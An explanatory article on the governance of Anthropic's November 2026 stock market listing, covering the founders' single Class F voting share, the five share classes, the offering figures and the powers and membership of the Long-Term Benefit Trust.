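# Founder voting control and public-benefit governance in Anthropic's 2026 stock market listing

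## What did Anthropic sell in November 2026, and who controlled it before?

Anthropic is a San Francisco artificial intelligence company that develops the Claude models. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after the largest initial public offering up to that time. Buyers got a full claim on the company's future profits and one vote per share, but not control. Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly own a company that holds a single special share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of the board.

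On the morning of the listing, chief executive Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to make its systems safe and would not bend to business pressure, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Shareholders who want higher profits might object to that promise, while those who bought because of it might one day want to enforce it. Either group's power to act depends on the share classes, some private contracts and the corporate law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated.

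### Some terms

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the general public. Investment banks, acting as underwriters, buy the shares from the company at a fixed offering price, less a fee, and resell them to investors. Investors then trade the shares with each other on an exchange. The company receives nothing from these later trades, however high the price goes.

Before a company can sell shares to the public, it must file a registration statement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The main part is the prospectus, which describes the company's business, its finances, the shares on offer and the risks of owning them. Early versions leave the price and number of shares blank. The final prospectus fills them in and takes precedence over any draft or newspaper report that differs from it. The SEC reviews the filing and declares it effective,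 which allows the company to sell the shares but does not mean the SEC has judged them worth buying.

A shareholder's most important vote is usually the one for the board of directors, which appoints and dismisses the chief executive and approves the company's largest decisions. A company's charter, which Delaware calls the certificate of incorporation, can divide the stock into classes with different voting and economic rights. Economic rights are claims on dividends and on what remains if someone buys the company or it closes. When some shares carry more votes than others, the company is said to have a dual-class structure, even if it has five classes, as Anthropic now does. Anthropic is also a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules, because one holder or group has more than half the vote for directors, and this lets it skip some of the exchange's governance rules.

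Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a type of for-profit company under Delaware law. Directors of an ordinary corporation are responsible mainly for its shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic's directors have a balancing duty to weigh those interests against the interests of people affected by the company's conduct and against a public benefit named in its charter. For Anthropic, that means developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long term.

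### From founding to first trade

Seven people who had left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021. Dario Amodei became chief executive and his sister Daniela Amodei president. In 2023 the company created the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), a body of up to five trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and have the right to choose directors. Anthropic raised money from private investors in a series of funding rounds. The last, on 28 May 2026, raised $65 billion and valued the company at $965 billion.

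Four days later, on 1 June, Anthropic announced that it had sent the SEC a confidential draft of a registration statement. A confidential draft lets a company settle the SEC's questions before competitors and investors see its figures. Anthropic gave no price or number of shares, and said only that it would have the option to go public after the review, if the market allowed.

Journalists reported in August and September that Anthropic planned to give its founders voting control. The company amended its certificate of incorporation in September, but the amendment gave the founders no such control. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, guessed on 7 October that a second, more interesting amendment would follow just before the offering closed. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), published on 26 October, supported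 the guess by stating on its cover page that the company would issue the founders' special share immediately before completing the offering.

Bercea's *Anthropic IPO* lists the three amendments that followed and their dates. The first, on 2 November, added third-quarter results, which showed revenue of about $17.0 billion, compared with $4.59 billion in all of 2025, and an operating loss of $567 million. On 10 November, Anthropic gave a price range and a share count in the second amendment and began its roadshow, the meetings at which a company's managers and banks pitch the shares to investors. The third amendment came on 17 November.

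The SEC declared the registration statement effective on 18 November, and Anthropic set the offering price the same day. It filed the final prospectus on 19 November, the first day of trading. The stock first traded shortly before noon in New York at $111.50, 34% above the offering price.

### The offering in figures

On 10 November, Anthropic (2026) planned to offer 825 million shares of Class A stock, the class that the public can buy, at $70 to $78 each. Eight days later, Anthropic (2026) increased the offering to 980 million shares and priced them at $83 each. The underwriters also had a 30-day option to buy another 147 million shares, and they bought all of them at once, as Anthropic (2026) reported when the sale closed on 20 November.

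| | Planned, 10 November | Priced, 18 November | Closed, 20 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A shares sold by Anthropic | 801,351,354 | 956,351,354 | 1,103,351,354 |
| Class A shares sold by existing holders | 23,648,646 | 23,648,646 | 23,648,646 |
| Total | 825,000,000 | 980,000,000 | 1,127,000,000 |
| Price per share | $70 to $78 | $83 | $83 |
| Gross proceeds | $57.8 to $64.4 billion | $81.3 billion | $93.5 billion |
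| Anthropic's part | $56.1 to $62.5 billion | $79.4 billion | $91.6 billion |

Most press accounts use the $81.3 billion figure from 18 November, and NPR still used it the day after the closing. That figure is correct for the 980 million shares in the final prospectus, but it leaves out the $12.2 billion that the underwriters' option added.

All the shares added as the offering grew were new ones issued by Anthropic. Existing holders' sales stayed at 23.6 million shares, worth just under $2 billion, and Bercea reports from the final prospectus that these sellers were the seven co-founders. Each co-founder owned about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, so together they sold roughly 1.4% of their holding. At pricing, Anthropic expected to keep about $78.8 billion from the shares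 it sold, after the banks' fees and other costs, according to Vonk (2026) in *Anthropic goes public*, which cites the company's notice of 19 November.

Alongside the public offering, Anthropic sold 313,253,007 shares of Class N stock, which ordinarily has no vote, for about $26.0 billion. It sold them at the public offering price of $83 a share in a private placement, a sale to chosen buyers without SEC registration. The buyers were Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC, all companies that make chips or rent out computing power. Google and Nvidia bought about $10 billion each. The public offering did not depend on the placement, and together they raised $119.5 billion before costs.

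Anthropic's total value at $83 a share depends on which shares are counted. Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, gives the usual press figure of $1.5 trillion. Bercea shows that this figure requires about 18.14 billion shares, including options and other stock that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued. According to the final prospectus, 13.22 billion shares were outstanding after the offering and the placement, which puts the value at about $1.10 trillion. The smaller count is better for questions of ownership because unissued shares can't be voted. By that count, the 980 million shares in the public offering were about 7.4% of the company. Retail investors were allocated less than a fifth of the offering.

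### The board before the listing

Until November 2026 the founders had no extra votes. They held common stock, as employees did, and their influence came from the size of their holdings and from the jobs they did. In the post of 7 October, loops describes the board as it then stood, working from the certificate of incorporation. There were seven seats:

- Common shareholders elected two directors, Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei.
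- Preferred shareholders elected one, Yasmin Razavi. Private investors in a young company usually take preferred stock, which ranks ahead of common stock if the company fails or someone buys it.
- The Trust elected four. Three were in place: Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan of the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft. The fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

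The Trust already had the right to choose most of the board, but the empty seat left it with three directors out of six. Under the certificate, the chief executive could break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. If the board had split that October between the Trust's directors and the rest, Dario Amodei would have decided the question. The Trust could have gained a majority by filling the seat, and loops said it should do so without further delay.

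The preferred shareholders' director had one power of her own, over certain kinds of new stock, such as stock issued under a new employee option plan. If the board issued such stock without her approval, the certificate would protect earlier investors from dilution, a reduction in their percentage stake. Earlier versions of the certificate went further, requiring the consent of either that director or 61% of the board for matters listed in a secret agreement.

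This account is probably right about the seats, but Anthropic had not announced which group chose Liddell, and loops assigns him to the Trust by elimination. The Trust's own trust agreement and a voting agreement among shareholders were also not public at the time, and either could have limited whom the trustees could pick.

The founders' ordinary shares would not have given them control of a listed company. The seven founders each held about 240 million shares, for a total of roughly 1.7 billion, or an eighth of the 13.22 billion outstanding after the offering. Because Class N holders do not normally vote, the founders would have had somewhat more than an eighth of the votes, but still well short of half.

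### The five share classes

The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's stock after the listing. In the table, "general vote" means the vote on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the three directors whom the Trust does not choose. The seven co-founders hold their special share through the Founder LLC, a limited liability company. Anthropic put about 5% of the company into the Public Benefit Fund.

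| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors; also the co-founders and other employees | One per share; all Class A shares together have 49.9% of the general vote | Full |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |
| F (one share) | The Founder LLC | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google; also the Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
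| T (one share) | The Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors; no general vote | None |

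## How do seven founders hold 50.1% of the vote through one share?

Each founder owned less than 2% of Anthropic. Even combined, their ordinary shares would have given them limited voting power after the company went public, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Anthropic therefore created the Class F share and asked its existing shareholders to approve the plan, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

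### What the founders can decide with it

Anthropic published the main terms of the Class F share on 26 October, and its last amendment before the listing kept the same terms. The Founder LLC's 50.1% of the general vote applies to shareholder proposals and to the election of the three directors whom the Trust does not choose. Two of the three are Dario and Daniela Amodei. The third had not yet been named in September, when Reuters reported on an early copy of the filing in an article that Ya Libnan republished as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026).

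Shareholders of a Delaware company also vote on most mergers and on changes to the charter. These usually need a majority of all outstanding votes, including those not cast, and the Class F share alone provides that majority. Delaware law gives a class of stock a separate vote on some charter changes that would harm it. If Class A holders had such a vote, the founders could vote only their own Class A shares.

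The founders cannot use the Class F share to fill the Trust's four seats. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) warns against adding the founders' power to the Trust's as if both were percentages of the same vote. Even if the Founder LLC wins every general vote, it chooses only three of the seven directors. Together, the Founder LLC and the Trust can choose the entire board without any votes from public shareholders.

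### Why new stock does not dilute the share

The number of votes attached to the Class F share changes with the number of other votes. Let N be the votes that all other stock has on a general matter. In practice N is the number of Class A shares, because the other classes do not normally vote on such matters. If the Class F share has F votes, F must equal 50.1% of the total:

F = 0.501 × (F + N)

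F = (0.501 ÷ 0.499) × N ≈ 1.004N

With 10 billion Class A shares, for example, the Class F share would have about 10.04 billion votes. The Founder LLC would still win by 50.1% to 49.9% if every Class A holder opposed it. In the filing, Anthropic warns buyers of Class A stock that they generally cannot change the outcome of a shareholder vote "regardless of how they vote".

The Class F share usually makes up more than 50.1% of the votes cast, because some shareholders do not vote. If holders cast only 80% of the other votes, the total is 1.004N + 0.8N, or 1.804N, and the Class F share makes up about 55.7% of it. If they cast only 60%, it makes up about 62.6%.

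The founders also hold about 1.68 billion Class A shares together, or 12.7% of the 13.22 billion shares outstanding. If all outstanding shares could vote, these would give the founders another 6.3% of the general vote, for a total of about 56.4%. The real figure is probably higher because the outstanding shares include Class N stock, which does not vote. If a quarter of the outstanding shares were Class N, the founders would own about 17% of the Class A stock and have 58.6% of the general vote.

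If Anthropic had 10 billion Class A shares and issued another billion, the Class F share's votes would rise automatically from about 10.04 billion to 11.04 billion, keeping it at 50.1%. An investor with 100 million Class A shares would fall from 0.50% of the general vote to 0.45%. Class A holders would bear all of the dilution, including the founders on any Class A shares they own.

Anthropic had promised a large amount of stock before the listing. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) lists about 2.85 billion shares that the company might still issue under options and stock awards, on top of the about 13.09 billion it then expected to have outstanding. Issuing those shares would reduce every Class A holder's percentage of the vote but not the Founder LLC's. The same would happen if a business partner sold its Class N shares to an outsider, because they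 would generally convert into voting Class A shares.

### Why the share has no economic rights

The Class F share has no economic rights, so Anthropic could give it more than half the vote without reducing anyone else's claim on the company's profits. The founders make their money from Class A stock, on the same terms per share as any other holder.

In a takeover, the founders would get the same price as the public for each Class A share and no extra payment for the Class F share. They could still refuse an offer that most other shareholders wanted to accept, and they would bear only part of the cost of refusing.

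### How the Founder LLC decides

The LLC's members are the two Amodeis, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish. Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021, is not a member, although the company acknowledges that people often call him a co-founder (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*).

A majority of the members decides how to vote the Class F share, so any four of the seven can control it. Dario Amodei has one vote, and even with his sister's support he needs two more votes. This spreads power more widely than at SpaceX, where the recent IPO concentrated it in Elon Musk.

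Popular AI describes the rule as a majority of the continuing founders, so the number needed to direct the share falls as founders leave. Three could direct it if five remained, and if only three remained, two people would control 50.1% of the general vote.

The founders might also fail to agree. If all seven vote, they cannot tie on a yes-or-no question, but six can split three to three, and seven can divide their votes among several candidates for a board seat so that none gets four. Lichtenberg reports that the Class F votes then follow the split in the Class A votes. Popular AI also describes them as following the Class A vote, and its wording suggests a proportional rule.

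Suppose the founders are deadlocked over a proposal and Class A holders support it by 60% to 40%. Under a proportional rule, the Class F share's 50.1% of the vote would split the same way, with 30.06% for the proposal and 20.04% against. Class A's 49.9% would add 29.94% for and 19.96% against, so the total would also be 60% to 40% and Class A holders would decide the outcome. If the whole Class F vote went to the winning side instead, the proposal would pass by about 80% to 20%. The choice between the two rules would matter only for a decision that needed more than a simple majority.

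A deadlock would therefore give public shareholders real power over a general vote, so the founders have a reason to settle their disagreements first. But three founders in a group of six might prefer a deadlock to a compromise if they expected Class A holders to take their side. Such splits may be rare, because the seven have stayed together since founding the company and some of them met more than a decade ago.

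According to the Reuters article in Ya Libnan, a founder can lose membership of the LLC by quitting, dying or selling too many shares, and can also be removed for "cause". So a founder who resigned from Anthropic in protest could lose any say over the Class F share. A dissenter who wanted to vote against the other founders would have to stay at the company, which Dario Amodei runs.

### How little stock the founders need

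Each co-founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. A co-founder with 240 million shares would keep 48 million, worth about $4.0 billion at the offering price of $83. Lichtenberg writes that a co-founder could give away as much as 98% and still have a say over the controlling vote. This implies that a co-founder must keep about 2% of the original holding, or 4.8 million shares.

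The table shows what the founders would have in each case if all seven stayed in the LLC and voted together. It uses 13.22 billion outstanding shares and treats all of them as voting stock, which slightly understates the founders' votes.

| Part of holding given away | Shares left per founder | Value per founder at $83 | All seven founders' part of the company | Their part of the general vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
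| None | 240 million | $19.9 billion | 12.7% | 56.4% |
| 80% | 48 million | $4.0 billion | 2.5% | 51.4% |
| 98% | 4.8 million | $0.4 billion | 0.25% | 50.2% |

If the founders kept the pledge, they would give up four-fifths of their wealth in the company but only about five percentage points of the general vote. At the lower limit, three remaining founders with 4.8 million shares each would own about 0.11% of Anthropic and still control the Class F share.

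Anthropic's founders can give away most of their wealth and still keep control, which a more common dual-class structure would not have allowed. Many companies give their founders shares with ten votes each, which usually become ordinary shares when the founders sell them or give them away. If Anthropic's founders had ten votes for each of their 1.68 billion shares, they would start with about 59% of the vote and have about 21% after giving away 80% of the shares.

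A founder who donates shares may still be able to vote them. According to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities. If other founders make similar arrangements for their donations, their part of the general vote will fall by less than the table shows.

### When the founders' control ends

The Class F share's sunset depends on how many founders remain, not on a date. Lichtenberg reports that the share goes away once the LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days, so at least five would have to leave first. Quitting is one of the ways to lose membership, so a mass resignation could end the founders' control, but shareholders could not trigger the sunset by vote.

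The September Reuters article describes the count differently, with the sunset starting when two or fewer co-founders "or their successors" remain. If successors count, the LLC might keep its 50.1% long after the original seven had gone, provided it could replace them. Lichtenberg worked from the filing Anthropic published in October and mentions only the founders. A later Reuters article, KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, also ties the end of the Class F share to the departure of most co-founders. These later accounts are the better guide, although a short summary could easily omit a provision about successors.

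The founders' voting power through the Class F share has no end date, but the share alone does not let them run Anthropic. The Trust's directors can form a majority of the board and replace the chief executive. The founders control daily decisions through their jobs, which the share does not guarantee. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, correctly treats the voting power as open-ended, but attributes too much to the share in concluding that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely through it. He expects the Trust to run the company once enough of them have left.

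Once the share is gone, Class A holders will have the whole general vote, but they will not be able to replace the board quickly. KSL reports that the board will then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. Shareholders normally elect one group of a staggered board like this each year. If each group included one of the three seats that the Trust does not fill, Class A holders would need three annual elections to replace all three directors, and the Trust would still choose the other four. Staggered boards were once a common defence against hostile takeovers, but most large US companies now elect all their directors every year.

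### What controlled-company status lets Anthropic skip

Nasdaq normally requires a majority of a listed company's directors to be independent, and the company's executives don't count as independent. It also requires independent directors to oversee executive pay and director nominations. A controlled company may skip these requirements, but it must still have an independent audit committee to oversee its accounts.

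Anthropic has used the exemption on nominations to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating and corporate governance committee, according to KSL. Such committees usually propose candidates for the board. She is also the company's president, chairs the board and has one of the seven votes in the Founder LLC. She can therefore help propose candidates and help decide how to cast the votes that elect them.

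KSL attributes the controlled-company status to the Trust's power over the board, not to the Class F share. If that is right, Anthropic would keep the exemptions after founder control ends, because the Trust would still elect most of the directors.

### Should people with so little stock have so many votes?

Anthropic says it chose the structure because the seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The company also tells investors that its governance could lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests and lower the value of Class A stock. People familiar with the plan said the aim is to insulate the founders from outside shareholder pressure, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*.

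The argument is that if Anthropic delays a model for safety reasons, its shareholders lose revenue, while most of the people the delay protects own no shares. Shareholders with a majority of the general vote could replace the three directors outside the Trust's control, or support proposals that put profit first. The Class F share prevents this as long as the founders still want to be cautious.

Anthropic points to its decisions to limit access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong cybersecurity abilities, and not to build image and video generators. Both cost it possible revenue. These decisions are some evidence of the founders' intentions. They are much weaker evidence that the founders needed 50.1% of the vote to act on those intentions, because the company made both decisions before the Class F share existed, when the founders had no extra votes.

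The main objection is that votes without ownership weaken accountability. People who own a large part of a company lose money when they run it badly, and other shareholders can usually vote them out. If Anthropic's value fell by $100 billion, the founders would together lose about $12.7 billion on their present holdings. After giving away 80%, they would lose about $2.5 billion, and at the 98% limit about $250 million. Their control of the general vote would be almost the same in all three cases. Wise objects that public shareholders must trust the founders' stewardship because they cannot change it by voting.

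A smaller stake could also make the founders better stewards, because they would gain less personally from putting profit ahead of safety. This is a fair argument when safety and profit conflict. It applies less to ordinary mistakes, such as overspending on computing power or keeping a poor manager, because shareholders and the public both benefit from a well-run company.

Outside shareholders sometimes press for more caution. Reuters gives the example of Meta, which agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who raised them at its annual meetings. Anthropic's Class F share would be just as effective for outvoting shareholders who thought the founders were taking too many risks.

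## What can the Long-Term Benefit Trust do?

The Trust fills four of the seven seats on Anthropic's board, and a majority of the board can overrule or dismiss the chief executive. If the founders took a risk the trustees thought reckless, the trustees could try to assemble a board that would stop it. They would have to act through the directors, because the Trust doesn't run Anthropic and has no direct authority over its staff.

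When Anthropic announced the Trust, it explained that the directors of a public benefit corporation may weigh the public's interests against profit, but the public cannot hold them to it. Directors answer to whoever elects them, normally the shareholders. Under the Trust, trustees with no financial stake in the company elect most of Anthropic's directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes this as Anthropic's main addition to the ordinary public benefit form.

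### How many directors the Trust elects

The Trust's power comes from its Class T share. Anthropic combined the Trust's 1,000 Class T shares into one in September 2026, according to loops.

Anthropic describes the Trust's directors on the cover of its registration statement as "a majority of the authorized members" of the board, a count that includes empty seats. The board has seven seats, so a majority is four, which is also the number Stokel-Walker (2026) gives in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. Accounts that say three may be counting only the directors in office. Older descriptions can also confuse readers because the Trust's rights grew in stages. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, still wrote in October that the Trust could elect a growing share of the board and "eventually a majority".

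Reed Hastings, one of the three directors the Trust had in place, is the board's lead independent director. The other two, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, make up its safety and risk committee, according to KSL, so people the Trust chose do the board's specialist work on safety. Anthropic attributed Narasimhan's appointment to the Trust and cited his experience of getting more than 35 new medicines developed and approved. This experience is relevant to AI because drug companies must show regulators that a product is safe before they sell it. Liddell worked at Microsoft and later in the Trump White House.

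The fourth seat had been empty since May, and Anthropic does not appear to have announced a new director before the listing.

### How the Trust could stop a decision

Suppose Anthropic planned to release a model that the trustees believed was dangerous. The trustees could first object in private, since Anthropic describes advising the board and the company's leaders as part of their job. If the managers went ahead anyway, the trustees could take their concerns to the directors they had elected. Those directors could vote to delay the release or, in an extreme case, to replace the chief executive.

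The trustees could not tell the directors how to vote, because directors owe their duties to the company and have to use their own judgment, whoever elected them. But the trustees could remove a director who ignored them and elect someone else, and most directors would know this before voting.

This takes time, because the trustees would have to learn of the plan, agree that it was dangerous, and perhaps find a new director willing to join the board during a dispute. A company can release a model in a day, so the power to replace directors is better suited to a disagreement that builds over months, such as a steady weakening of safety standards, than to a single urgent decision.

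The Trust's majority is also narrow. Its four directors can outvote the other three if they all agree, but if one sides with the other three, the rest lose four to three. With one seat empty, as in October, they could at best tie, which left Dario Amodei with the final decision in the kind of dispute for which Anthropic created the Trust.

The Trust's directors have a stronger position on mergers and charter changes, because Delaware law normally requires the board to approve these before shareholders vote on them. The Trust has no shareholder vote on these proposals, but its four directors could stop one from reaching shareholders. The founders could use the Class F share to defeat anything the Trust's directors had approved, so neither side could ordinarily merge the company into another without the other's agreement.

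The trustees' duties limit how far they should go. Like the directors, they must use their powers to see that Anthropic combines the pursuit of profit with its mission. A trustee who wanted to stop all development of advanced AI would have trouble reconciling that with a mission to develop it responsibly.

### Advance notice, and who approves a release

Anthropic must tell the Trust in advance about certain actions. In the certificate that applied before the listing, loops found that these included transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the company's shares. The likely purpose is to give the trustees time to work through their directors before an action is complete.

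Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article by Theo Francis, describes the Trust as able to block important decisions. That is true if it means through a board majority, but the notice rights that loops describes would not give the trustees a veto of their own.

It is also unclear whether the notice rule covers the release of a new Claude model. Giving another company a copy of the model would be a transfer in the ordinary sense. Customers who use Claude over the internet never receive a copy, so releasing a model to them might not count. The trustees would probably hear about a major release anyway, but they might have no right to advance notice.

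Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, looked for a rule on who has the final say over a powerful but possibly dangerous model. He told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board. At OpenAI, by comparison, a safety committee within the non-profit that controls the company has written authority to halt a release.

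Executives usually make a company's daily decisions, and the board steps in when it chooses to. Without a specific rule, Dario Amodei or someone under him could therefore approve a release unless the directors had reserved that decision for themselves, which they could do at any time by majority vote. With all four seats filled, the Trust's directors could pass a rule, without waiting for a crisis, that models above a certain level of risk need the board's approval.

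The trustees can also speak publicly through a commentary at the end of Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to publish every year. Trustees who had lost an argument in private could use the commentary to warn investors and the public. But it appears in the company's report, after a foreword by Daniela Amodei and the company's self-assessment. It is also too infrequent to affect most releases.

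### The trustees

Four of the Trust's five seats were filled when Kahn described its membership on 21 October, and there is no sign that a fifth trustee was appointed before the listing a month later.

| Trustee | Background | Joined |
|---|---|---|
| Neil "Buddy" Shah, chair | Chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health organisation | 2023 |
| Richard Fontaine | Chief executive of the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington | 2025 |
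| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the US Federal Reserve | July 2026 |
| Christopher Stubbs | Astrophysicist at Harvard University and its former dean of science | October 2026 |
| Vacant | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, left in August 2026 | |

Bernanke led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis. Anthropic expects his judgment to help it anticipate how advanced AI will affect workers and economies. Stubbs is best known for helping to show that the universe's expansion is accelerating. He also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence and technology. He has written about how to reproduce research done with AI when the same question can produce different outputs from a model each time.

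Two of the four trustees had joined within five months of the listing. Only Shah had served from the start, which probably gives him more influence than his one vote alone would.

### How trustees get the job

Trustees serve for one year at a time and elect new trustees themselves. Neither the founders nor the shareholders have a formal vote. loops cautions that the trust agreement could contain further rules on selection.

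Two of the founders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, were on the Anthropic board that chose the first five trustees in 2023. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve the mission but could also raise doubts about the trustees' independence. Both effects could last well beyond the first group, since people tend to choose successors who share their outlook. They should weaken as the membership changes, and four of the original five trustees have already left.

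It is harder to tell how far the founders influence later appointments. Kahn writes that Anthropic named Stubbs to the Trust, although under the published rule the trustees would have elected him. Daniela Amodei praised the choice, saying that Stubbs followed the evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field". A company would normally announce an appointment and welcome the new trustee. It would matter more if Anthropic's executives had proposed Stubbs or could reject a candidate.

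One-year terms make it easy to replace a trustee who neglects the work, but also one who disagrees with the rest. A trustee with a longer term could object to a popular decision without facing re-election by the same colleagues a few months later.

### What counts as a financial interest

Anthropic says that trustees are paid but hold none of its equity and take no share of its profits. Lichtenberg reports the rule as a ban on holding the company's stock directly, which seems to allow investments through a fund. Trustees would find such indirect holdings hard to avoid, because a company of Anthropic's size will end up in many ordinary retirement funds. The amounts would usually be too small to affect anyone's judgment.

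The prospect of a future job at Anthropic is a more serious concern. Cuéllar left the Trust to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that he acted improperly as a trustee, but his move shows the other trustees that they could also get a senior position there, and anyone who hoped for one would have a reason not to antagonise Dario Amodei. A rule that former trustees must wait several years before working for the company would address this problem, which a ban on holding stock while in office does not.

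### What investors knew about the rules

The agreements that govern the Trust were still secret in early October, and loops pointed out that the Trust does not have to make its own public filings. Francis similarly complained in the article Bilanz published on 22 October that Anthropic was seeking public investors without disclosing the rules of a body with enormous influence over it.

Four days later Anthropic published its registration statement, with sections on its governance and the risks this governance creates for investors. The filing covered what would happen if the Class T share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission. KSL reports that the directors would still have to follow the charter's public-benefit provisions. The 33 exhibits also disclosed some private arrangements, including a 12% cap on Amazon's stake, according to Rijo.

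This was a large improvement on what investors had known at the start of the month. Still, anyone judging the Trust needs the exact terms of its agreements more than a summary of its purpose. Anthropic says on the cover that the Trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove the company's directors, which implies exceptions. Investors would also want to know how many trustees must agree to remove a director, and whether an outvoted trustee may say so publicly. Frazier was still unsure who decides on a dangerous release when he spoke to Stokel-Walker more than three weeks after the filing appeared.

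### Empty seats and missing expertise

Until Stubbs joined in October, the Trust had two vacancies among its own members, as well as the empty seat on the board. If the trustees decide by simple majority, two people could have controlled its choice of directors for part of the autumn. The trustees left seats open while Anthropic was preparing its stock market listing and giving the founders control of the general vote, when the Trust needed every seat filled. However, a slow search can be a careful one, and a bad appointment might do more harm than a few months' delay.

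Mowshowitz objects to the kind of people on the Trust, which he calls "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". His description fits the trustees. Anthropic says it intends them to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Fontaine covers national security, Bernanke public policy and Shah social enterprise. Stubbs has a strong scientific background, but none of the four has made a career in AI safety.

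The original five trustees did include such a person, Paul Christiano, a researcher known for his work on making AI systems act as their developers intend. He joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls Anthropic's main competitor, in September 2026.

Anthropic says it wants trustees with expertise in many areas, and there is a reasonable case for this. AI could affect employment and international security as well as create technical dangers, and few AI researchers know much about central banking. Trustees don't need to test models themselves, and experience running large institutions may help them recognise when managers are hiding a problem.

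The case is weakest when the trustees must decide whether to believe the company's own account of a model. The Public Benefit Report begins by assessing progress on the technical problems of AI safety and ends with the trustees' comments. Trustees who cannot judge the evidence themselves have to rely on Anthropic's staff or outside advisers. Independent advisers could make up for much of the missing expertise if the trustees could show them confidential information. Appointing an experienced safety researcher to the vacant seat would be simpler.

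### Dependence on five people

Frazier told Stokel-Walker that giving five people such consequential powers is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". One of the five seats was vacant, which left four people holding those powers.

Every board depends to some extent on its members' character, but most have outside checks that the Trust lacks. A director who performs badly can lose an election, and large investors lose money when they choose directors badly. The trustees elect each other and own no shares, which protects them from pressure to put profit first but also means they lose little personally if they are passive.

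The mission gives the trustees no clear standard to meet, either. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic's governance leaves the company wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Trustees can therefore defend almost any decision as a fair balance, including doing nothing. Written conditions that required them to act, such as a failed safety test, would make the outcome depend less on their character. But it is hard to write such conditions for a technology that changes every few months, and a company might learn to satisfy the wording without serving its purpose.

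The Trust is not known to have removed a director, so nobody outside Anthropic can say how the trustees would behave in a serious conflict. They would need more than the legal right to act. OpenAI's board used its authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Four days later, after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors, Altman was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

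## Can the founders, employees or shareholders overrule the Trust?

Anthropic's employees can vote through the Class E stock that the company created for them at the listing. If they revolted, they could vote against the Trust as well as threaten to resign. OpenAI's employees had no vote when they helped force the board to take Sam Altman back in November 2023. Anthropic's founders and employees together could probably end the Trust, but only if all seven founders agreed.

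Anthropic's charter and separate agreements for the Trust and the founders contain the exact rules, and their wording prevails over any journalist's summary. Rijo identifies the agreements as Exhibits 99.1 and 99.2 to the registration statement.

### Dissolving the Trust

Two days after the listing, NPR reported that dissolving the Trust requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote among shareholders with voting rights. Any one co-founder could therefore block a dissolution. The trustees probably could not, since NPR mentions no vote for them.

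Shareholders had some power over the Trust long before the listing. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that shareholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic had not shown it could do anything they disliked. The threshold for changing the Trust without its consent later rose to 85% of the voting power, according to Longterm Wiki (2026), a reference site that uses an AI model to check its entries against sources. This is weaker evidence than the agreement itself.

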